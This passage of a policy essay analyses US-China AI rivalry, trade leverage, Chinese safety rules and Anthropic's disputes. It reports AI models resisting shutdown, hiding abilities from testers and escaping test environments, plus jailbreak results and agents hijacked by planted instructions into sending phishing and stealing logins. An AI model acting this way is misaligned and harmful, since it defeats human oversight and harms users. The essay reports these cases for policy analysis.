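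Some of Ding's other objections are weaker. He criticises Anthropic for offering only two scenarios, one democratic and one authoritarian, when companies already combine American and Chinese technology, as the American search company Perplexity does by offering its subscribers a Moonshot model. But that overlap doesn't show which government would benefit from a more capable model. Ding concedes that Anthropic's claim that the Communist Party would have had first access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos has some merit, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might apply. He responds to Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies copy by pointing to its own $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. The comparison is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it doesn't show how much Chinese developers depend on distillation.

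The last assumption is that a close race makes developers less responsible. Ding doubts that a large American lead would necessarily be safer, and quotes a passage on the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. But that passage is about the number of competitors, not the distance between them. When the teams in the model know each other's capabilities, a leader with a bigger margin can take more care, which supports Anthropic's argument.

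Ding makes his most important point for diplomacy in a footnote, where he writes that if Anthropic really wants to work with China on safety, it is hard to ignore that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation. He thinks this would matter especially if governments came to rely on checks built into chips to verify agreements. China might accept monitoring features on American chips as a condition of buying them, but it has no reason to if it can't buy them, and Washington would have no control over the design of Chinese replacements. Ding allows that the controls may be worth the harm to cooperation, and mainly wants Anthropic to admit that harm.

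A reader who admired Ding's book commented below the article that he makes an analytical mistake by not taking seriously the chance that AI will improve massively within a short time. Events since May have strengthened this objection. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models four years earlier could barely write a coherent line of code, and that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. That is fast diffusion as well as fast progress, though in the companies best prepared for it.

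Ding's history fits some uses of AI better than others. A drone force needs factories, minerals, trained units and supply lines, as Bauschard points out, and a better model doesn't provide them. A cyberattack needs mostly software, so the attacker who breached South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 could use a Chinese model without any military reorganisation. A lead of several months may therefore matter a great deal for network security but make little difference to a war at sea.

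### Who gains from talk of a race

Anthropic would profit from some of the policies it recommends. Chinese open-weight models compete with its products at much lower prices, and chip controls make those models harder to develop and run. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf concludes that the industry should not be left to police itself.

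Chinese critics go further. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that AI companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate how powerful and dangerous AI is. Once people believe that AI will decide national security, he said, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks that Amodei wants to protect his company from Chinese open models. Global Times is a state newspaper that opposes chip controls, so its choice of experts is not neutral. But the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya made much the same accusation about open models.

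Amodei's interests are a reason to check his claims against other evidence, especially the claim that compute is decisive, but they don't show that he is wrong. They also don't explain all of his proposals, since outside evaluators and a legal speed limit would restrict Anthropic too. If the company only wanted to hurt Chinese competitors, it could have asked for chip controls alone.

### Why China might refuse second place

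China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. The ministry treated an executive's personal essay as if it were American policy, but its reaction suggests how Beijing would receive a similar official proposal. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, saw a contradiction in asking China to cooperate while openly trying to slow it down.

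Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accept much of this objection. They argue that China will not agree to a slowdown that puts it permanently in second place. Alesziegler, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, reasons that China's leaders have good grounds to think they can catch up in AI, because China was behind in almost everything in about 1990 and has since reached the frontier in many fields.

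A slowdown could preserve or erase the American lead, depending on its terms. If both countries agreed to progress at half their present speed, the United States would keep its lead, and a Chinese developer now four months behind would need eight months to reach the Americans' current level. A ceiling on capability would erase the lead, because American companies would reach the ceiling first and then wait while Chinese companies caught up. alesziegler thinks the two likely outcomes are an equal ceiling and a continued race.

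Beijing has little reason to accept a plan that slows both countries and preserves the American lead. An equal ceiling is easier for China to accept but would eliminate that lead, which Bessent and many others most want to keep.

A very large lead could also give China the motive for a preventive attack that Goldstein and Salib described. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought American companies were close to human-level AI. Under Anthropic's plan, Washington would spend a year or two building the advantage it later hoped to bargain with, and Chinese leaders would be able to see this happening.

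### The threat to throttle trade

Goldstein and Salib still think the United States needs leverage. They propose that Washington be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions, which would make continued racing more expensive for China. Unlike a permanent chip ban, the threat would be meant to bring China into an agreement on pacing AI development that binds both countries.

The invented race game from the case for cooperation shows when pressure might work. When Washington put the risk at 0.5 and Beijing put it at 0.1, restraint failed because Beijing expected 90 points from racing alone and only 55 from holding back. A trade penalty for racing would change Beijing's choice if it took away more than 35 points. Pressure could then produce an agreement even though the two governments still disagreed about the risk.

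The pressure would have to be heavy, since thirty-five points is almost two-thirds of the value that Beijing places on sharing the benefits of AI. If Chinese leaders think AI will transform their economy and armed forces, an ordinary tariff won't outweigh those gains. Restrictions severe enough to do so would also hurt American companies and consumers, and Beijing might doubt that Washington would keep them in place for long.

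For export controls to work as leverage, Beijing would also have to believe that agreeing would end the pressure. Amodei wants to coordinate with China and keep the controls, so under his plan Beijing could not get them lifted by cooperating. A government can keep a chip rule as a lasting defence or offer to relax it in a deal, but it can't do both with the same rule.

### What pressure has achieved so far

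The chip restrictions of 16 November 2026 were a small test of whether pressure would end talks. Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen and called for closer coordination, contrary to a strong reading of Ding's warning, and there is no evidence that the restrictions caused the apparent delay to the November dialogue. But China made no new public commitment on AI in Shenzhen. The chip rules were not up for negotiation, so the episode is little evidence of what China would offer to have them relaxed.

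Chinese demand for chips is a better guide to American leverage. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Yet Bessent has described weak Chinese demand for Nvidia's H200, even though Washington had allowed its sale. Both reports may be accurate, since Chinese developers may want more advanced chips than the H200 or may already be renting them abroad. Beijing may also be discouraging purchases so that Chinese chipmakers have customers.

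If developers are renting better chips in Southeast Asia, closing that route would increase American leverage. But if Beijing is giving up American chips on purpose, it has accepted a slower AI industry for some years in exchange for independence, and a threat to withhold chips will influence it less each year.

Anthropic rightly argues that the controls did not create China's wish for chip independence, because Beijing had begun its big chip programmes years earlier. But the controls may still have given Chinese companies more reason to buy from domestic suppliers. Judging by the Huawei figures, China still seems far from independence. The United States therefore probably has real leverage over Chinese AI for the next year or two, and Ding's worry about self-reliance applies more to the 2030s.

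Trade pressure has produced one clear technology agreement between the two governments, the Busan deal of October 2025, and China applied much of that pressure. If Washington threatened to restrict trade over AI, Beijing could threaten to cut off rare earths again, and the most likely result would be another deal in which each side suspends a measure that hurts the other. That deal could include limits on AI, but China would probably want relief from the chip controls in return.

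## What China wants from talks and how its developers handle safety

Beijing wants relief from American chip controls, but Chinese officials also ask for an equal say in the rules for AI and reject plans that cast China as the danger. On 14 September 2026, after Amodei called for a slowdown, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI (Lim, 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*).

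### The official position

On the day of Guo's rebuke, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which treats some of Amodei's fears as real. TC260 works on AI under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The framework's preface describes AI as starting to improve itself and says people may be unable to foresee or control its development. The committee mentions models that refused to shut down, models that hid their abilities from testers, and models that escaped a test environment and entered real systems. The last example is probably a reference to the Hugging Face break-in.

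TC260 wants AI to stay under human control at all times and calls for work on shared rules for catastrophic risks. But it puts innovation and development first, so it treats human control as a condition for building AI rather than a reason to build it slowly.

In the same list of risks, TC260 writes that certain countries use technological monopolies and export restrictions to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. A Chinese delegate could therefore argue that safety talks should cover chip export controls.

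Xi set out a similar pair of priorities at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, calling first for openness and shared benefits, then for security and control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces the pairing to 2014, when Xi declared that a country can't be secure unless it develops, and can't develop unless it is secure. Webster thinks the Chinese government knows that the two can conflict but insists on having both.

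Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank. If Trump was right, the two presidents agreed on the pace of AI, but not in the way Amodei had hoped.

China also presents itself as the country that will share AI with everyone else. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Tsinghua researcher Zhou Bo said China's international cooperation is aimed mainly at the needs of poorer countries, through open-source models, infrastructure and training. The policy is generous, but it also helps Chinese developers, because a free model can win users in countries where few people can afford an American one.

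China's preferred forum for worldwide AI rules is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025 and wants to base in Shanghai. At the time, Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* described the details and timetable as vague. By September 2026, TC260 was calling the organisation an authoritative, open platform and wanted countries to coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards.

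Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, expects the organisation to resemble the AI networks China has built with South-East Asia and other groups of countries. Colville thinks those networks exist to export Chinese AI products and Chinese ways of governing them. China's 2017 plan for AI named the country's international standing as the main benefit, ahead of security and economic growth.

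Dialogue with Washington lets China be seen as an equal of the United States, which the organisation can't do. The two are independent, so American officials can discuss AI incidents with Beijing without joining the organisation.

### Disagreements inside China

Chinese scholars who work on relations with the United States generally want more cooperation than the two governments have agreed to. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, argues that if each country treats every advance in AI as the other's loss, safety cooperation will become politically difficult when it is most necessary. Xiao wants the two countries to discuss testing and agree on confidence-building measures for military AI and cyber operations. Xiao asks Washington for "a shift in mindset" but does not ask Beijing for one. Xiao and Zhou both work at the Tsinghua centre that takes part in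 unofficial talks, and their public remarks probably stay within what the government will tolerate.

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. SCSP reports that he began with political security, warning that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He called for stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring of risks, and more Chinese technology, but did not propose slowing AI development.

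Other parts of the government are responsible for promoting AI use. The State Council wants more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. SCSP says the economic planners and the industry ministry favor speed while the security ministry and the CAC favor control, though it admits the division is imperfect. It also finds little in the Chinese military's public doctrine to suggest that officers want restraint.

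China could probably meet its AI adoption targets with models no more capable than today's, so the targets are less of an obstacle to a limit on frontier training than they may seem. A cap on the largest training runs would deprive China of a chance to overtake the United States, but its factories could still install AI agents.

SCSP judges that scientists worried about catastrophe have less power than either group of ministries. These scientists have some institutional support, however. The Shanghai AI Lab has written a framework for frontier risks with "yellow lines" and "red lines". In February 2025 China set up a network of institutions as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank.

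Not all Chinese experts share the scientists' alarm. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that in the winter of 2025–26, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. That was before the Hugging Face break-in, and TC260's later framework gives the danger more prominence.

For Chinese developers, the most pressing risk is usually political. SCSP thinks they worry more about breaking a content rule, which could threaten their business, than about crossing a future danger threshold.

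### Political content and catastrophic misuse

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese official who promises safe AI may be promising to stop an out-of-control agent, prevent a data leak or keep criticism of the Party out of a chatbot's answers.

Controlling political content means stopping a model from giving answers that the authorities consider false, subversive or embarrassing. Preventing catastrophic misuse means stopping it from helping someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid. A company can do well at one and badly at the other. For example, its chatbot might refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown but still explain how to make a nerve agent if a user disguises the request as a story.

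In American tests in 2025, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), and more often repeated the Communist Party's account of events. One of the models also complied with most malicious requests when the testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards. The tests didn't measure compliance with Chinese law, but the results suggest that strict political control had not produced strong protection against misuse.

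The *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the group Human Rights in China, describes a study that found China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. An American company that adopted a joint safety standard without reading it closely could therefore end up endorsing censorship. A standard limited to pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control would mostly avoid this problem.

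### What the rules require

China regulates AI companies more heavily than the United States does, but most of its binding rules concern content, data and consumers. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) found that enforcement intensified that year, driven by rules on labelling AI-generated material and new rules for particular sectors. The table below summarises how the main measures affect a company with a frontier model.

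| Measure | Legal force | What it asks of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on generative AI and labelling | Binding | File algorithms, undergo security assessments, control banned content and label AI-made material |
| Incident reporting | Binding | Report certain incidents to the authorities |
| AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law | Binding, but adds no new duties | Nothing new |
| Export controls proposed in October 2026 | Draft | Do not export AI that generates malware, and accept restrictions on exporting tools that find software flaws |
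| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Grade risks, manage AI agents and guard against loss of control |
| State-backed safety tests | Voluntary | Register a model for testing |
| Seoul commitments and a Chinese industry pledge | Voluntary | Assess severe risks and take precautions |

None of the binding measures clearly requires developers to test whether a model can help with biological weapons or will try to escape human control before they release it. Regulators can write precise prohibitions when they want to. In 2026 they banned companies from offering virtual partners and family members to minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

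The CAC has preferred guidance for frontier risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that after its rules on generative AI, the regulator kept its influence through TC260's annual frameworks rather than rushing to make more binding law. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, calls the latest framework a yardstick that officials can use when supervising companies. A developer that ignores it still takes a risk, though a smaller one than if it broke a law.

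TC260's treatment of open-weight models has developed slowly. In the 2025 version, the committee acknowledged that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones, but it proposed little more than better assessment. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the acknowledgement significant but the remedy unsatisfying. The 2026 version adds prohibitions on how people may download and use open models. These may restrain Chinese companies that fear their regulator, but they won't stop criminals abroad. TC260 also acknowledges that an open model's safeguards may not last.

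In July 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts were warning that a regulatory shift might be close. In August, Webster thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. The export controls Beijing proposed in October are the nearest it has come to a binding rule on dangerous capabilities. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), they would ban exports of AI that creates or mutates malware and restrict tools that search for vulnerabilities. Their effect on open models depends on whether publishing weights counts as exporting such a tool. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* said the rules were "not the end of open weight".

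The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs the state-backed tests. It began them in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to recruit companies, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that CAICT added frontier risks in February 2026. Five months later, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described another state-led benchmark, which addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), though a model could avoid both and still help someone build a weapon.

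Few Chinese companies have signed international commitments. Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the safety commitments that developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Others later joined the pledge organised by the Chinese industry alliance.

### How many developers publish tests

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic wrote that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. None had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic competes with these companies and does not say in the paper who made the count.

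A later figure, attributed to Concordia AI, is 5 of 10 developers. The share rose from 23% to 50%, but the earlier list had 13 developers, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Dropping three companies that publish nothing from the earlier list would raise its share to 30% without any company changing its behaviour. If the later list left out smaller developers, that selection probably explains some of the increase.

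Both figures measure disclosure, which is easier to count than testing. According to SCSP, DeepSeek reportedly evaluates its models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results. That prevents outsiders from checking the work, but it is a different failing from not doing the work. A company that publishes one superficial test would also score higher than one that runs ten good tests in private.

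The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, asks expert reviewers to grade companies on a wider range of practices. No Chinese company reached the top three in the December edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025). But the reviewers praised several practices that Chinese law requires, and noted that Z.ai had begun to share more about how it assesses risk. American companies don't set a very high standard either. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

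### How the models behave

The best-known measurement comes from CAISI, which compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic and published the results around the start of October 2025. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards), R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the study, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

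CAISI also tested the models as agents in a simulated environment, planting instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow these instructions. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or stole login details.

CAISI is part of the US government, and it also compared the models' prices and politics, so other evidence would be useful. Still, the difference between 94% and 8% is too large to blame on a slightly unfair choice of questions. The result is narrower than people sometimes assume, because it covers one jailbreak and one DeepSeek model from May 2025, which the company has since replaced. It doesn't mean that the model would comply with 94% of harmful requests made without a jailbreak.

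Other testers have found similar weaknesses. Near the end of 2025, Colville and colleagues at the China Media Project took about five minutes to get instructions for making explosives, fentanyl and anthrax from DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, using an old trick that OpenAI had long since blocked. They used only a handful of prompts, so their results can't be used to estimate a failure rate. DeepSeek has said that a separate "risk control system" protects its service, but that system was presumably working during the tests, because the researchers tested R1 on DeepSeek's own website.

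DeepSeek's own figures support this. According to Colville, its technical papers report a jailbreak rate up to three times higher than those of comparable models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. Alibaba is also Chinese, so the comparison is a reason not to treat all Chinese developers alike, although Colville's own test found that Alibaba's Qwen was vulnerable too.

Evidence on models from 2026 is more mixed. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April that found Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction far more often than American frontier models did. The CAISI and SaferAI tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 also found weak refusals in biology. The state-affiliated Chinese think tank that gave loss of control a low priority found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

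Among Chinese organisations, Concordia AI runs the broadest regular comparison of AI model risks. Its monitor covers cyberattack, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control in models from 15 developers worldwide, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed an important threshold. These trends suggest that better refusals may not be enough when models become much more capable, but they combine American and Chinese models, so they don't show whether Chinese developers are catching up on safety.

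### Moonshot's promise

In October 2026 Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the material and practice environments it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro as a precaution, while keeping the model's general coding skills, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported. Users can train away a model's refusals, but a skill it never learned is harder to restore, at least without suitable data and compute.

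Disappointingly, the finished model still roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. General skill at writing and understanding code may be enough to make a model good at cyberattacks. Removing the data may still have reduced the model's ability, but nobody outside Moonshot can check this by comparing it with a version trained on the full data.

Moonshot had promised only that its open weights would not extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It could keep that promise as long as some closed model was better at attacks. However, criminals can download Kimi but not Anthropic's closed models. Moonshot could set a more useful limit by comparing each new release with the best open model already available.

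### Whether weak practice makes talks pointless

This evidence could mean that Chinese developers and officials care too little about catastrophic misuse for cooperation to be worthwhile. Colville leans toward this view and expects "China first, not safety first" whenever the two conflict, though he still wants China included in talks. The old jailbreak is evidence for his view, because OpenAI blocked it years ago. A company still vulnerable to it in late 2025 has probably chosen to spend its effort elsewhere, and a seminar with American engineers would not change its priorities.

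The other reading is that weak safety practice makes cooperation more valuable, because there is more to improve and people everywhere can download the models. This is convincing where the obstacle is a lack of knowledge. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested two such subjects at a Brookings event in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026): how to evaluate the risk of losing control, and how to test a system that may behave differently once it recognises a test. He also asked how to build test environments that will contain a model. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment three months earlier, so American developers need the answer as much as Chinese ones do.

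Chinese developers need pressure to prevent jailbreaks more than they need shared research. China's regulators already assess AI services and can threaten a company's business over a politically sensitive answer. They could treat instructions for making a pathogen the same way, and American officials could ask them to. Beijing would lose little by agreeing, since it gains no obvious commercial or military advantage from a chatbot that explains how to grow anthrax. It would be harder to persuade Beijing to restrict cyber capabilities, because its intelligence services may want them.

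Poor testing also affects the incident channel, because a developer that doesn't look for dangerous behaviour is more likely to have an accident and less likely to notice it in time to warn anyone. China has binding rules on reporting incidents, but its guidelines for AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* noted. American negotiators could therefore first ask which AI failures a Chinese company must report to its own government, and then which ones that government will report to Washington.

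## Whether criticism of China's political system is inconsistent

Some people who favour cooperation think American developers have no standing to refuse it on moral grounds. Anthropic attracts most of this criticism, because it so often describes AI as a contest between democracies and authoritarian states. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. American developers refuse to help China because its government is authoritarian.
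2. These developers, or their own government, do comparable things.
3. So the refusal does not rest on principle.
4. So it should not stand in the way of cooperation.

The second premise rests on four complaints. American developers take money from Gulf monarchies, and they object to Chinese copying after training their own models on other people's work. The US government has tried to force a developer to drop its limits on military use, and it has wide surveillance powers of its own. Only the first two complaints are about companies, so a company could be guilty of both and still have resisted the government conduct described in the other two.

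### The evidence from Xinjiang

The critics' main evidence against Beijing comes from Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live. Anthropic writes that state security agencies there have systematically used facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring, and that this allowed repression on a scale human officers could not have managed alone.

Anthropic is not a neutral source, but independent investigators reached similar conclusions years earlier. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app used by the Xinjiang police and found that it flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in the region might amount to crimes against humanity. China rejects this and describes its policy as counter-terrorism.

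The police app was closer to a large database with rules for flagging people than to a frontier model, so repression on this scale did not need advanced AI. Authoritarian rulers have always depended on people to watch and arrest other people, and Anthropic worries that powerful AI may remove that limit. Xinjiang makes this forecast more believable because the authorities there have used the tools they had.

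Anthropic also says that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. Jeffrey Ding, who has covered AI surveillance for years in his newsletter ChinAI, shares the concern but thinks it is a big leap to conclude that repression will take hold around the world if China keeps pace in AI. He quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who liken this reasoning to the mistaken American belief that the internet would spread democracy. They doubt that Chinese infrastructure makes a government repressive if it wasn't already. Their objection to the global forecast is fair, but the equipment could still help governments that are already repressive.

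### Money from Abu Dhabi

The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's warnings with its investors. MGX, an AI investment firm backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, invested in Anthropic in February 2026 and again in May. The United Arab Emirates, to which Abu Dhabi belongs, has no political parties or free press, and speech that damages "national unity" can lead to life imprisonment or execution. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, gives the country 18 out of 100.

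MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the Emirates' national security adviser. He also chairs the AI company G42, which a University of Toronto researcher linked to ToTok, a messaging app that the Emirati government reportedly used for surveillance.

Anthropic declined to comment. The closest thing to a reply is a 2025 internal memo by Amodei, which The Intercept quotes. Amodei accepted that Gulf investment would benefit "dictators" and give them some soft power over the company. But he thought that never letting a bad person benefit was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on", and he wanted the capital. He expected accusations of hypocrisy and dismissed them as a "Comms Headache".

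The sums have grown since then. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports that MGX bought more shares when Anthropic went public in November, and that its unrealised gain was about $20 billion on 19 November. Qatar's sovereign fund invested again in the May round, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) notes that MGX also owns stakes in Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI. MGX joined OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate data-centre project in January 2025, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*.

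Taking a government's money is different from giving it a technology. An investor gets a share of the profits but not a model's weights, and The Intercept itself says the Emirati stake is probably small and its influence limited. Anthropic also has a reason to focus on China rather than the Emirates. It calls China the regime "most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism", and China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded developers close to the frontier.

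But Anthropic also writes that it is concerned about any powerful authoritarian system with access to frontier AI. The Intercept found internet records suggesting that G42 and MGX have set up their systems to let staff use Anthropic's tools. The records don't show how staff use the tools, so they are not evidence of surveillance. Still, Anthropic has restricted Chinese-controlled companies since September 2025. It is hard to see why a harmless Chinese-owned business should be a greater worry than a company chaired by the Emirates' intelligence chief. The most likely explanation is that the Emirates is an American partner and China is a rival, which may be a good reason but isn't the one Anthropic usually gives.

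### The Pentagon's demands

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited mass domestic surveillance and letting AI alone decide to kill. On 23 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth summoned the company and demanded unrestricted military use, which it refused. Four days later Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it, according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026). Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The US government had previously applied such labels only to companies from hostile countries.

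Anthropic sued, and the courts have split. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company and permanently barred it from enforcing the measures before her, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. But Hegseth had also used a second law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold his designation of the company under that law. The majority accepted his argument that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

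Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

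Some defenders of the Pentagon deny that it behaved undemocratically. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, argues that elected leaders, not corporate executives, should regulate the armed forces. Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, replies that voters' right to choose their leaders does not oblige any private company to supply whatever those leaders want. He thinks the Pentagon could reasonably have ended the contract and bought from someone else. That seems right, which is why the order to contractors matters more than the lost contract. Wiblin also describes offers that nobody can refuse as a mark of undemocratic countries such as China, so by his standard the Pentagon was behaving like the governments Anthropic warns about.

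In June the administration imposed an export control on Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported. David Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way around the safeguards of the company's Fable 5 model, and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that officials had not identified specific concerns. The government had wanted fewer limits on a model in February, and in June it wanted stronger ones. A person could consistently support the second demand and oppose the first, but in both cases the government acted quickly against a company that refused its demand.

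### How Chinese commentators saw the dispute

Anthropic published its distillation accusations against Chinese companies on the day of Hegseth's summons. When the US government acted against Anthropic a few days later, Chinese social media users mostly enjoyed the irony, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*. Anthropic had campaigned harder than any other Western AI company against Chinese access to technology, and it now faced a label associated with Huawei.

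*Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, identifies a more serious criticism. American officials have long warned that Chinese companies' products are hard to trust because Chinese law can compel the companies to help the intelligence services. Chinese commentators now ask why anyone should trust American AI if Washington can demand access to it as well. The think tank notes that Beijing benefits from making American governance look chaotic, but accepts that the commentators have found "a real contradiction".

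Many Chinese observers also said that China had settled the matter long ago, because nobody there had ever pretended that a company could limit how the army used its products. In boasting of this, they conceded what American critics say about Chinese companies. A user of a Taiwanese forum made the same point as an accusation, asking whether DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, would dare tell the Chinese army what it could use DeepSeek for.

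Not every Chinese writer thought Anthropic was inconsistent. A column on Guancha, a Chinese news and commentary site, argued that Amodei's basic fear is of capable AI without constraints, whoever holds it, and that Anthropic therefore "draws red lines in both directions", against Chinese companies that copy its models and against an American military that wants unlimited use of them. Chinese opinion on autonomous weapons is also less settled than the boasts suggest. ChinaTalk cites a February 2025 article in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, in which the professor Zhu Qichao treated responsibility for a machine's mistakes as an open problem.

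The Guancha column seems fairer to the company than most of the mockery. The Pentagon dispute is evidence against the American government, and holding it against the developer that refused is strange.

### Surveillance and the ability to refuse

American surveillance powers are extensive. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, allowed the government to make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk.

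After newspapers published the secret documents, a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the phone programme was unlawful, and Congress ended it that year. These checks are the best reply to the claim that the two systems are alike. They were slow, since the programme had run in secret for years, but they worked. Uyghurs in Xinjiang have no independent court or opposition party that could protect them in this way.

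The Anthropic case is similar. The company publicly refused its own country's defence ministry, won in one court and lost in another, and sold shares on the stock market less than two months after losing. Wiblin notes that its competitors OpenAI and Microsoft supported its lawsuit, and cites a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to favour letting AI companies restrict military use as to oppose it. No Chinese developer appears to have defied its army in this way. But Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars, and if the September ruling stands, other companies will know that refusing may be expensive.

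These differences matter a great deal to Americans but much less to foreigners. The Intercept claims that Anthropic's technology has helped the United States bomb Tehran in the American and Israeli war against Iran. People in Tehran can't vote in American elections, and American courts rarely protect them. Someone in Shanghai who worries about American military AI is in the same position. So American democracy gives Americans a good reason to want their own country to lead, but Chinese officials will not find it very reassuring.

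### Copied models and copied books

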